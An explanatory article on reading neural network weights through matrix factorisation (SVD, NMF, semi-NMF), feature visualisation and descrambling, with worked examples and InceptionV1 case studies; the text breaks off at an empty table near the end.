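# Interpreting neural network weights with dimensionality reduction and feature visualisation

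## Weights, directions and optimised images

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Its behaviour follows from its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can look up every weight, but doing so usually reveals very little about how the network works.

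Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it studies how a network responds to particular inputs. A smaller body of work examines the weights themselves, using dimensionality reduction, which summarises a large table of numbers by a few components, and feature visualisation, which produces a picture of what some part of a network responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. They also noted that researchers rarely looked at the weights of any layer except the first.

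### What a layer computes

At any moment each unit in a layer has an activation, a single number. Write the activations of one layer as a list, or vector, h. The activations of the next layer are then

h′ = ReLU(W h + b)

Here W is the weight matrix, with one row for each unit of the next layer and one column for each unit of the current layer, and b is a list of constants. The network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, max(0, z), to each number separately, so negative numbers become zero and positive numbers stay the same. Before the ReLU, unit j of the next layer has the value bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢhᵢ. Activity in unit i excites unit j if the weight Wⱼᵢ is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

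Because of the ReLU, no single matrix describes what several layers do together. Without it, two consecutive layers would be equivalent to one, since W₂(W₁h) equals (W₂W₁)h, and a network of any depth would reduce to a single matrix.

Networks for images are mostly convolutional. The activations of a convolutional layer form a block with three axes, two for position in the image and one for the channel, where a channel is one feature detector applied at every position. Because the same detector runs everywhere, its weights depend only on relative position, and the weights between two layers make up an array with four axes: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. In symbols,

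h′[x, y, k] = ReLU( b[k] + Σ W[i, j, c, k] · h[x+i, y+j, c] )

with the sum running over the offsets i and j and the input channels c. If one fixes the input channel and the output channel, what remains is a small grid, perhaps five by five, showing where around a given point the first channel excites or inhibits the second. If one fixes the offset instead, what remains is an ordinary matrix from input channels to output channels.

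Researchers did much of the early work on reading weights in one image classifier, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and built it for that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights, and a ReLU follows every convolution. The first layer has 64 channels and the last convolutional stage has 1,024. Most of the network consists of modules, with names such as mixed3b, in which convolutions of several sizes run side by side on the same input. A module first passes its input through bottlenecks with fewer channels, which save computation but are awkward to interpret. In mixed3b, for example, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 32 before a 5×5 convolution expands them to 96.

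Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose InceptionV1 for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its units seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. Success on InceptionV1 is therefore weaker evidence about networks in general than success on a randomly chosen network would be.

### Why hidden weights are hard to read

The first layer of an image network is easier to interpret than later layers because its weights can be viewed directly as pictures. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows the 96 first-layer filters of its network this way. Each filter has 11×11×3 weights, and the three input channels are the red, green and blue of the photograph, so the weights form a small colour image. Some of the images are striped patterns of various orientations and widths, and others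 are coloured blobs. A second-layer filter in the same network has 5×5×48 weights, and a third-layer filter has 3×3×256. These filters have too many channels to display as a colour image, and a viewer would not know what any of the channels represented.

Voss and colleagues describe three problems with interpreting hidden layers. One is contextualisation. A weight links two units, and a reader can interpret it only by knowing what both units respond to. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) illustrates this with a program in which every variable has the value "???", and concludes that one must understand the units before the weights between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines units in mixed3b that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. It plots the 5×5 grid of weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation.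 The positive weights lie along an arc, with zeros or small negative values around it. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. A reader who knows what the two units respond to can see from the grid that the later unit assembles a long curve from short pieces tangent to it.

Often the two units of interest interact indirectly, through other layers, so no stored array contains a weight from one to the other and the researcher has to compute one. For example, the curve detectors sit behind a bottleneck, and the grid that Olah and colleagues plotted shows the product of the 1×1 and 5×5 weights, leaving out the ReLU between them.

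Dimensionality and scale also make weights hard to interpret. A single 3×3 convolution in the last module of InceptionV1, from 192 channels to 384, has 663,552 weights. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in the whole network. Voss and colleagues generally looked at only the largest weights, but they admitted that they did not know how much of the explanation lay in the many small ones. Dimensionality reduction is the alternative, and it produces objects more general than units.

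### Directions and the images that excite them

A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its units. Written as a vector v, it has the response v · h = Σᵢ vᵢhᵢ. A single unit is the simplest case, with a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. Feature visualisation looks for the image x that makes this response as large as possible:

maximise v · h(x) over images x

where h(x) is the layer's activation vector when the network receives x. In a convolutional layer one can take the activations at a single position or add them up over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly did the latter, which gives an image for a whole channel.

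The search works by gradient ascent. One starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter v · h(x), moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∇ₓ(v · h(x))

with η a small step size. Training uses the same calculus with the roles exchanged: there the images stay as they are and the weights change, whereas here the weights stay as they are and the image changes.

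A simpler approach is to pick the photographs that produce the highest response from a collection. *Learned Features* gives the standard objection that if the top photographs for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, we can't tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. In an optimised image, the content is there because it raised the response. But optimisation tends to return one extreme example. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first obtained an image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. They then optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, and some of the results had no eyes. The unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. The photographs that excited it supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. It seems sensible to use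 both kinds of evidence.

Plain gradient ascent produces noise rather than recognisable pictures. The noise is full of high-frequency patterns that strongly excite the unit but do not occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert linked these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They suspected that the patterns arise partly because layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones create a checkerboard in the gradient, but they did not claim to understand them fully.

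One remedy is transformation robustness. Before each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so the search in effect maximises the average of v · h(T(x)) over many small transformations T. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, but a curve or an eye still works. *Feature Visualization* used mild transformations over 2,560 steps: shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8, scale changes of at most 5 per cent, and rotations of at most 5 degrees. Its program also adjusted the strengths of spatial frequencies instead of pixels. It rescaled them so that fine detail did not grow faster than coarse shapes, and used a colour space with the usual correlations between colours removed.

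Other constraints have their own drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step removes noise but also discourages genuine edges. Restricting the search to the output of a second network, one trained to generate realistic pictures, gives the most photographic results but makes it hard to tell which network supplied the content. Every usable feature visualisation involves some such choice, so the image never depends on the direction v alone. The method also cannot establish by itself how reliably the image shows what the direction responds to in ordinary photographs.

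Single units have no special mathematical status, and one can visualise any direction v, but only experiments can show whether the result means anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than units did. *Learned Features* describes a firmer test, in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced 256 channels with 256 rotated mixtures of them. The network performed just as well, but fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a concept that people had labelled in a set of images. There should therefore be a reason to single out a direction before visualising it. In the study of weights, the reason is that the direction accounts for a large share of the weight matrix.

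### Weights, activations and attributions

Researchers visualise several kinds of number inside a network, and these are easy to confuse. Weights are fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input. An attribution estimates how much one unit contributed to one output on one input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calculates it by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

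Between adjacent layers, and before the ReLU, the rate is the weight, so the attribution from unit i to unit j is Wⱼᵢhᵢ. Suppose that a window detector has a weight of 0.8 to a car detector. If the window detector's activation is 5 on one photograph, it contributes 4 to the car detector's sum. On a photograph with no window, the weight is still 0.8, but the activation is 0 and the contribution is therefore 0. Across several layers, the rate varies from one photograph to the next because the input determines which ReLUs pass a signal. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore treats attribution between adjacent layers as well founded, but acknowledges that many attribution methods used over longer distances had proved unreliable.

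### Units that respond to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. Polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

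One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues traced an apparent example. Layer mixed4c contains a unit that detects cars, with wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and its car signal is spread over a number of units that mainly detect dogs. This saves units for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because a later layer can still separate the two.

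A layer with two dimensions can represent three recoverable features if they occur one at a time and their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, its direction gives a response of 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two features occur together, each of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. Layers with hundreds of dimensions have room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions.

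*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two units may have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the units, so each unit responds to both features. The essay lists two other possible causes, which are features that the network does not represent linearly and representations that contain no separate features. Someone decomposing weights can undo the 45-degree case with a well-chosen rotation. A rotation cannot fully separate features in superposition, because there are more features than units and a layer of n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions.

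Later work supports the suspicion that individual units are often the wrong parts of a network to interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Some of these directions were curve detectors that researchers had missed when examining units one at a time, even though curve detectors are one of the most closely studied families in the network. At least some units that had seemed uninterpretable also turned out to help represent interpretable features.

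### The two steps together

The method for reading weights has two steps. The first approximates the weight matrix by a sum of a few pieces, each of which pairs a direction vᵣ in the input layer with a direction uᵣ in the output layer:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ

Singular value decomposition and non-negative matrix factorisation are two common ways to approximate a weight matrix W as a sum of pieces uᵣvᵣᵀ, and they place different restrictions on u and v. The second step is to show what each direction responds to, using an optimised image, example images or, in a language model, words. For an input h, the approximation turns W h into a sum of terms uᵣ(vᵣ · h), and feature visualisation maximises vᵣ · h. One image can therefore show the pattern that activates a piece, and another can show what the piece promotes in the next layer.

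*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already combined dimensionality reduction with feature visualisation to study activations, and Voss and colleagues presented their article as applying similar ideas to weights. The earlier work took the activations that one photograph produces in one layer, flattened them into a matrix of positions by channels, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation. This reduced tens of thousands of activations to a handful of groups, each with its own optimised image. The groups describe only that photograph, so each new photograph requires a new factorisation. The weights of a given network need to be factorised only once, without any photograph, but the result therefore contains no information about which patterns of activation occur on real images.

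## Reducing a weight matrix to a few directions

A weight matrix usually has many factorisations that fit it equally well. If the output directions uᵣ are the columns of a matrix A and the input directions vᵣ are the rows of a matrix B, then W ≈ AB. For any invertible matrix R, the product (AR)(R⁻¹B) also equals AB, but its factors contain different mixtures of the original directions. A method has to add a condition to arrive at one answer. Singular value decomposition (SVD) requires the directions to be perpendicular, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries. These conditions come from the method, not the network, so a close fit to W does not show that the factors are meaningful.

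### Singular value decomposition

SVD writes a matrix exactly as

W = USVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns of V are the input directions and the columns of U are the output directions. Within each matrix, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. W scales activity along each input direction by the corresponding singular value and maps it to the matching output direction.

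*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial by an interpretability researcher, constructs the decomposition step by step. The first input direction, v₁, is the unit vector that W lengthens most. The length of Wv₁ is σ₁, and its direction is u₁. The second, v₂, is the unit vector perpendicular to v₁ that W lengthens most, and the process continues in the same way until W sends everything that remains to zero. The output directions are automatically perpendicular. If Wv₁ and Wv₂ were not perpendicular, turning v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would give a longer output, so v₁ would not have been the unit vector that W lengthens most.

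The main attraction of SVD is that its first k terms are the best possible approximation to W by k pieces, a result known as the Eckart–Young theorem. "Best" here means the smallest sum of squared differences between the entries, written ‖W − Ŵ‖² for an approximation Ŵ. The remaining error is σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …, because the squared entries of a matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values. The first k factors therefore account for a share

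(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

of the squared weights. Researchers often call this share the variance explained, a term from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA starts from a table of data, subtracts the average row from every row, and finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most. They are the input directions that an SVD of the centred table gives, and the variances are proportional to the squared singular values. One can treat a weight matrix as such a table, with each unit of the next layer as a data point and its incoming weights as the coordinates. But the average row is part of what the layer computes, and subtracting it can remove an important direction, as an example below shows.

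### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF looks for the matrices A and B that

minimise ‖W − AB‖² subject to A ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0

with k columns in A and k rows in B. Each row of W is then a sum of k parts in various amounts, and no part can cancel another. AudioLabs, a German audio research group, makes this point in its teaching material, where it also notes that other measures of distance give other variants of NMF. The method suits data that really are built by addition. It suits them less well if one cause removes what another has put in.

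No general formula gives the best A and B, so programs alternate between them. They start from random non-negative matrices, improve B while holding A fixed, improve A while holding B fixed, and repeat until the error stops falling. *Fast And Versatile NMF*, the guide to a software package, treats each half-step as a least-squares problem with a non-negativity constraint. A simpler rule multiplies each entry of B by a ratio:

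Bᵣⱼ ← Bᵣⱼ · (AᵀW)ᵣⱼ / (AᵀAB)ᵣⱼ

The ratio is above 1 where a larger entry would reduce the error and below 1 where a smaller entry would. Since every number in the ratio is non-negative, no entry can change sign. The rule for A has the same form.

The alternation may not reach the best factorisation. Guo and Holy (2024), in *An optimal pairwise merge algorithm improves the quality and consistency*, note that existing algorithms may stop at a poor solution, or at one of several that fit about equally well but contain different features. To address this, they start with more factors than the user wants and merge them in pairs. Before interpreting NMF factors, it is worth at least running the program from several starting points to see whether the same factors come back.

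Ordinary NMF cannot reproduce a weight matrix with negative entries, and trained networks nearly always have them, because units inhibit as well as excite. One-sided NMF drops one of the two constraints. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of InceptionV1 units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, specifies which one: the factor over channels must be positive, while the factor over positions may have either sign. If W has a column for each input channel and a row for each combination of output unit and position, the problem becomes

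minimise ‖W − AB‖² subject to B ≥ 0

Each row of B is a group of input channels with positive amounts, and A shows where that group excites and where it inhibits. This form is called semi-NMF. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to activations instead of weights. The algorithm again alternates between the two matrices. With B fixed, ordinary least squares gives the unconstrained matrix A = WBᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ in one step. With A fixed, a multiplicative rule updates B and keeps it non-negative.

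One can also keep both constraints and change the data. R Documentation's *Transforming from Mixed-sign to Nonnegative Data* describes a function that splits a matrix into its positive and negative parts, which ordinary NMF can then factor. A unit with weights (1,1,−1,−1) would become two rows, (1,1,0,0) for excitation and (0,0,1,1) for inhibition.

### A factorisation by hand

Suppose a layer has three units and four inputs, of which the first two detect windows and the last two detect wheels. Unit 1 takes input only from the window detectors, unit 2 only from the wheel detectors, and unit 3 from both. The table gives each unit's incoming weights and the amount of each factor needed to reproduce them.

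| Unit | Incoming weights | NMF: amounts of (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) | SVD: amounts of ½(1,1,1,1) and ½(1,1,−1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,2,0,0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | (0,0,2,2) | 0 and 2 | 2 and −2 |
| 3 | (1,1,1,1) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

Both factorisations are exact, but NMF returns windows and wheels, while SVD returns their sum and their difference. The singular values are the lengths of the two columns of SVD amounts, √(4+4+4) = √12 and √(4+4) = √8, so the sum direction accounts for 12/20, or 60 per cent, of the squared weights.

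The NMF factors are easier to visualise. An image optimised for the difference direction would contain windows and avoid wheels, so it would show only one end of the direction. The signs in an SVD are also arbitrary, since (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ, and a program could just as well return wheels minus windows. A reader therefore needs an image for each end of every singular vector.

PCA gives yet another result because it first subtracts the average row. The average of the three rows is (1,1,1,1), and subtracting it leaves (1,1,−1,−1), (−1,−1,1,1) and a row of zeros. The only component left is the direction (1,1,−1,−1). The subtraction has removed the direction (1,1,1,1), which had the largest singular value.

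The directions SVD returns also depend on which units the matrix includes. Without unit 3, both singular values are √8. When two singular values are equal, SVD can return any perpendicular pair of directions in the corresponding plane, such as windows and wheels, or their sum and difference. Adding unit 3 makes the singular values unequal, so SVD returns the sum and difference, even though units 1 and 2 have not changed.

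In the example NMF has only one exact answer with two factors, apart from their order and scale. Unit 1 reads nothing but windows and unit 2 nothing but wheels, which leaves no room for any other parts. Now take two units with weights (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2). The parts (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) still work, in amounts 2 and 1 for one unit and 1 and 2 for the other. But the two rows themselves would serve equally well as parts, each unit being one copy of its own row. So would (3,3,1,1) and (1,1,3,3), since

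(2,2,1,1) = ⅝(3,3,1,1) + ⅛(1,1,3,3)

and the other unit has the same amounts in reverse. In fact (1,1,t,t) and (t,t,1,1) give an exact answer for every t from 0 to ½. All of them have zero error, so the fit cannot help to choose between them. SVD does have a single answer here, apart from signs. It is once more the sum and the difference, now with singular values √18 and √2.

One-sided NMF constrains the answer even less, because amounts can be negative. For the original three units, ordinary NMF has a single answer, but one-sided NMF could also use the parts (3,3,1,1) and (1,1,3,3), with unit 1 as ¾ of the first part minus ¼ of the second. Which answer it gives then depends on the starting point, the algorithm or an added preference for factors with few non-zero entries. Clean factors from one-sided NMF are some evidence of structure in the weights, but the constraint alone does not guarantee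 that they are the only clean ones.

Perpendicular directions also cannot fully separate features in superposition. Suppose three units have weight vectors of length 1, each along the direction of a different feature, and these directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The two singular values are then equal, so SVD may return any two perpendicular directions in that plane, at most one of which lies along a feature.

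### Choosing how many factors to keep

With SVD, one computes all the factors once and then decides how many to keep, usually by plotting the singular values from largest to smallest. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* shows such a plot for a 1,024 by 768 matrix from a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. All 768 singular values are above zero, but most are small compared with the leading ones. A sharp drop in the plot is a natural cut-off, but if the values decline smoothly, the choice is a matter of judgement.

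NMF must be recomputed for each number of factors, and the factors in a smaller set need not reappear in a larger one. With one factor, the best answer for the three units above is (1,1,1,1), the same as in SVD. With two, it is (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), and the earlier factor is gone. A researcher should therefore check whether a factor still appears when the number of factors changes. *Visualizing Weights* reports that a very small number of components often explains much of the variance, and that a few factors are sometimes enough for a whole family of units. It also warns that a component can be polysemantic.

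Variance explained measures how well a few factors reproduce the weights, which can differ greatly from how well they reproduce the layer's output. Suppose the windows and wheels are equally active in every photograph, so that h = (x,x,x,x). The difference direction then contributes nothing, although it accounts for 40 per cent of the squared weights. If windows and wheels never appear together, the difference direction contributes whenever either is present.

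In general, the average squared error in the sums that reach the next layer is

trace[(W − Ŵ) C (W − Ŵ)ᵀ]

where trace means the sum of the diagonal entries and C is the matrix of average products of activations, with Cᵢⱼ the average of hᵢhⱼ over real inputs. This is proportional to ‖W − Ŵ‖² for every possible error only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that all units have the same average squared activation and that all products between different units average to zero. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so their products can average to zero only if no two units are ever active together. Hidden layers of real networks do not behave like that.

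Even the correct average error would measure only the error in the next layer's input. Later weights may discard an output direction or amplify it, and a small factor may be decisive for a rare class of images. To measure a factor's importance to the network's output, a researcher has to remove it and run the network. A later section covers large weights that do not help the network.

### Rescaling a unit without changing the network

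The size of a weight in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c makes its activation c times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by c then restores the next layer's original input. The network still computes the same function, although two of its weight matrices have changed.

Applying this rescaling to unit 1 in the example with c = 3 changes its weights to (6,6,0,0). The leading input direction moves from (1,1,1,1) to roughly (1,1,0.03,0.03), and its share of the squared weights rises from 60 to 88 per cent. The remaining direction now consists almost entirely of wheels. SVD now gives something close to the NMF parts instead of the sum and difference, even though the network still computes the same function.

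The exact two-factor NMF keeps the same parts, and only the amount for unit 1 changes, from 2 to 6. In an approximate NMF the parts can change too, because a larger row counts for more in the squared error. With one factor, the part shifts from (1,1,1,1) to nearly pure windows, as in SVD.

These scales are not entirely random after training, so the unmodified weights may still be informative. Alternatively, a researcher can set the scales by a convention before factorising the weights, for example by rescaling every unit to the same typical activation. The factors then also depend on the convention, and comparing them under two conventions is an easy way to test how robust they are.

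### Factors and the ReLU

The factors' contributions add together until the next ReLU. But the ReLU acts on each unit separately, not on an output direction that spans several units.

Take two units and two factors. One factor adds an amount t to both units, and the other adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second, which is the pattern (1,−1). Leave out the constants b. The effect of the (1,−1) factor on the activations depends on t:

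| t | Activations without the (1,−1) factor | Activations with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2,2) | (3,1) | (1,−1) |
| 0 | (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| −2 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The same factor at the same strength can keep all of its pattern, half of it or none, depending on the other factors. If each factor had fed only one of the two units, its effect would have depended only on its own amount. NMF has the same problem. Unit 3 in the earlier example receives both windows and wheels, and with a negative constant b it might stay inactive until both are present.

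*Visualizing Weights* says this misalignment with the activation functions is one drawback of factoring and makes analysis "much messier". Another is that a separate set of factors for every unit makes it hard to build a picture of the whole model, unless one converts the components back to units. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, by contrast, compares a singular vector pair to a unit with its own input and output directions, and suggests that the linearity and orthogonality of SVD help explain why its directions might be highly interpretable. That argument is stronger for a matrix whose output is used without first passing through a ReLU than for one whose output goes straight into a ReLU.

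### What descrambling proves about SVD

SVD also solves the problem posed by descrambling, a method that Amey, Keeley and colleagues proposed in 2021 for making a layer's weights readable. Descrambling multiplies a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix P (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and then undoes the multiplication, so the network's output stays the same. The task is to choose the P that makes the layer easiest to understand. For networks that process signals, they proposed choosing the P that makes the layer's output as smooth as possible from one unit to the next, like a recording over time. This P minimises ‖DPF‖², where the columns of F hold the layer's values before the nonlinearity for many inputs, and D takes second differences between neighbouring units.

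Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024) solved this problem exactly in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*. One optimal P is TUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components of the values in F, computed without centring and sorted from largest to smallest, and the columns of T are wave patterns sorted from smoothest to roughest. This solution pairs the direction in which the layer's values are largest with the smoothest wave, the next largest with the next smoothest, and so on.

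The connection with weights follows when the layer's inputs are white, which means that C is the identity matrix. The average products of the values in F are then WCWᵀ = WWᵀ, whose principal components are the output singular vectors of W. Substituting W = USVᵀ gives

PW = TUᵀUSVᵀ = TSVᵀ

The descrambled matrix keeps the input directions and singular values of W but replaces its output directions with waves. The theorem also requires distinct singular values and a layer no wider than the one before it. Under these conditions, SVD is optimal by a stated criterion of readability as well as for compression. The waves in T come from the criterion and would appear whatever the network had learned, so only the singular values and input directions carry information about the weights. When the inputs are not white, the principal components of the layer's values replace the singular vectors, and these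 components depend on the data.

Sule and colleagues tested the result on DEERNet, a network with two weight matrices that converts the signal from a double electron-electron resonance experiment into a distribution of distances. They computed P for the first layer in four ways, three by gradient descent and one directly from the principal components. The four matrices P were quite different, but the descrambled weights were nearly identical. All showed a notch filter, a pattern that blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The direct method also concentrated the weights most cleanly in low frequencies along the output axis. The relative size of the coefficients outside the low-frequency band was 0.79 before descrambling, between 0.05 and 0.08 after gradient descent, and 0.01 with the direct method. Some of this concentration occurs because the solution assigns the slowest waves to the largest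 components.

The researchers asked whether the notch filter was an artefact of D or of the training data. They compared the input singular vectors of the trained weights with the singular vectors of the physical equation that had generated the training signals, and found similar patterns, though the network's were noisier. This supports the idea that the first layer had learned to invert the equation approximately, and shows how closely the explanation follows the data. In the second layer, the leading principal components resembled a family of orthogonal polynomials, as Amey and colleagues had suggested.

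Sule and colleagues concluded that the explanations depend considerably on the input data, the architecture, the course of training and even the initialisation. As partial support, they proved that in an idealised network of two linear layers, the descrambled first layer reflects the correlations in the training data, while the second contains a rotation fixed by the random starting weights. Two such networks could therefore learn the same function but give different pictures of the second layer. They also proved that for a convolution with white inputs, the best P only reorders the units. These proofs rest on restrictive assumptions, and the researchers acknowledged that usually only the training data, and therefore only the first layer, comes close to meeting the condition on the inputs. They added that the method is poorly suited to layers whose correct interpretation is nonlinear and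 to patterns that extend across several layers.

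## Showing the factors of convolutional weights as images

A factor of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and a reader cannot interpret it without knowing what those units respond to together. For convolutional networks, *Visualizing Weights* describes four ways to turn these numbers into pictures, from a quick plot that requires no knowledge of the network to an optimised image for each factor.

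### Four displays of a unit's weights

The quick plot takes the incoming weights of one output channel, W[i, j, c], where i and j give the position and c the input channel. A colour picture has only three channels, so one-sided NMF reduces the input channels to three groups:

W[i, j, c] ≈ a₁[i, j]b₁[c] + a₂[i, j]b₂[c] + a₃[i, j]b₃[c], with every b ≥ 0

The grids a₁, a₂ and a₃ become the red, green and blue parts of one small picture, so a 5×5 filter gives a picture of 25 pixels. Voss and colleagues drew ten units of layer mixed4d this way and found orderly spatial patterns. They suggest the plot as an easy check that units are learning something. The plot doesn't show what a unit detects, because each colour stands for a group of channels that nobody has yet identified.

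Interpreting a weight requires labels for both the input channel and the output channel it connects. Researchers usually choose one output channel, select the input channels with the largest weights to it, and draw a grid for each input channel showing its weights at each position. They put an optimised image of each input channel beside its grid, and an optimised image of the output channel beside the whole set. Voss and colleagues compare these images to variable names in a program. If two families of units interact, such as earlier and later curve detectors, the grids can form a table with one family along each side. This display stays close to the stored weights, but it leaves out every input channel with a small weight, and its labels can mislead if the optimised images misrepresent the channels.

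One can also group the weights by position. At each position (i, j), the weights to output channel k form a direction in the input layer, and feature visualisation looks for the image x that maximises

Σ_c W[i, j, c, k] · h_c(x)

where h_c is the activation of input channel c. The result is a grid of images, one for each position in the filter. For a unit that detects cars, the upper images show windows and the lower ones show wheels. All the input channels contribute to each image, including those with negative weights, whose preferred patterns the optimisation tends to avoid.

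*Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that the display cannot capture cases where one position responds to several very different things. Suppose a position has a weight of 1 from both a channel for wheels and a channel for dogs' heads. Either pattern would excite the unit, but the optimised image might show a blend of the two, or only one of them.

The last display has one image for each factor, optimised to maximise Σ_c b_r[c] · h_c(x). The image shows what the channels in group r respond to together, and the grid a_r beside it shows where that group excites or inhibits the unit. This reduces the reader's work most when several units share the same factors. Layer conv2d2 of InceptionV1 has 192 channels, so six units that take input from it have 1,152 grids of weights. If two factors are enough for all six, a reader needs only two optimised images and twelve grids.

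### The high-low frequency detectors

The best-documented use of this display is on a family of units in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies fifteen units that respond to high spatial frequency on one side and low spatial frequency on the other. Spatial frequency measures how finely an image varies from place to place. It is high in fur and printed text, and low in a blurred background.

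The researchers established what the units respond to before they factored any weights. Optimised images showed the contrast between fine and smooth, even when several were optimised together with a reward for diversity. The researchers also collected the photographs that most strongly excited unit 136. Many show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others, such as one of a watermark's text on a plain area, contain no boundary between objects, so the unit is not simply detecting the edges of objects.

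The researchers also made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. Plots of a unit's response against a property such as orientation are called tuning curves, and are a standard tool in neuroscience. They are stronger evidence than a single optimised image because they show where the response stops.

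A network could build such a unit in at least two ways. It could place parts that have no orientation, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, on opposite sides. Or it could combine smaller detectors that already respond to a change of frequency in the right direction. These two designs would have different weights. In the second, a smaller detector would have positive weights in a stripe along the boundary.

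The weights fit the first design. Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to unit 110 of mixed3a come from two clusters of channels. One cluster excites the unit on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other detectors have the same two clusters, arranged at different angles. One cluster generally responds to fine textures and the other to smooth ones.

One-sided NMF summarises these clusters. The researchers multiplied the weights on either side of a bottleneck to get the weights from conv2d2 to six of the detectors, then factored the result. They repeated the analysis with conv2d1, one layer further back. The table gives the amounts of the five leading units in each factor.

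| Source layer | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The overall scale of an NMF factor is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a factor are informative, and the larger numbers for high frequency do not show that this factor matters more. In the high-frequency factor from conv2d2, the fifth unit has 59 per cent of the amount of the first. In the low-frequency factor, the figure is 77 per cent. Both factors are therefore spread over many units, the low-frequency one more evenly.

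The optimised image for the high-frequency factor shows a generic fine texture, and the one for the low-frequency factor shows a smooth texture. An image of one fine texture cannot prove that the factor responds to fine textures in general, so the researchers measured tuning curves for the factors too. This time each artificial image had a single region of texture, and they varied its frequency and rotation. Rotation had little effect on either factor. The high-frequency factor responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency factor to low ones, which is consistent with the optimised images.

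The spatial part of the factorisation shows how the low-frequency and high-frequency factors combine to form a detector. The low-frequency factor excites the detector on the side where it responds to smoothness and inhibits it on the other side, while the high-frequency factor has almost exactly the opposite pattern.

A detector with only two positions, left and right, shows why this works. Let F and S be the responses of the high-frequency and low-frequency factors at each position. A detector for fine texture on the left then computes

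F(left) − F(right) + S(right) − S(left)

| Image | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
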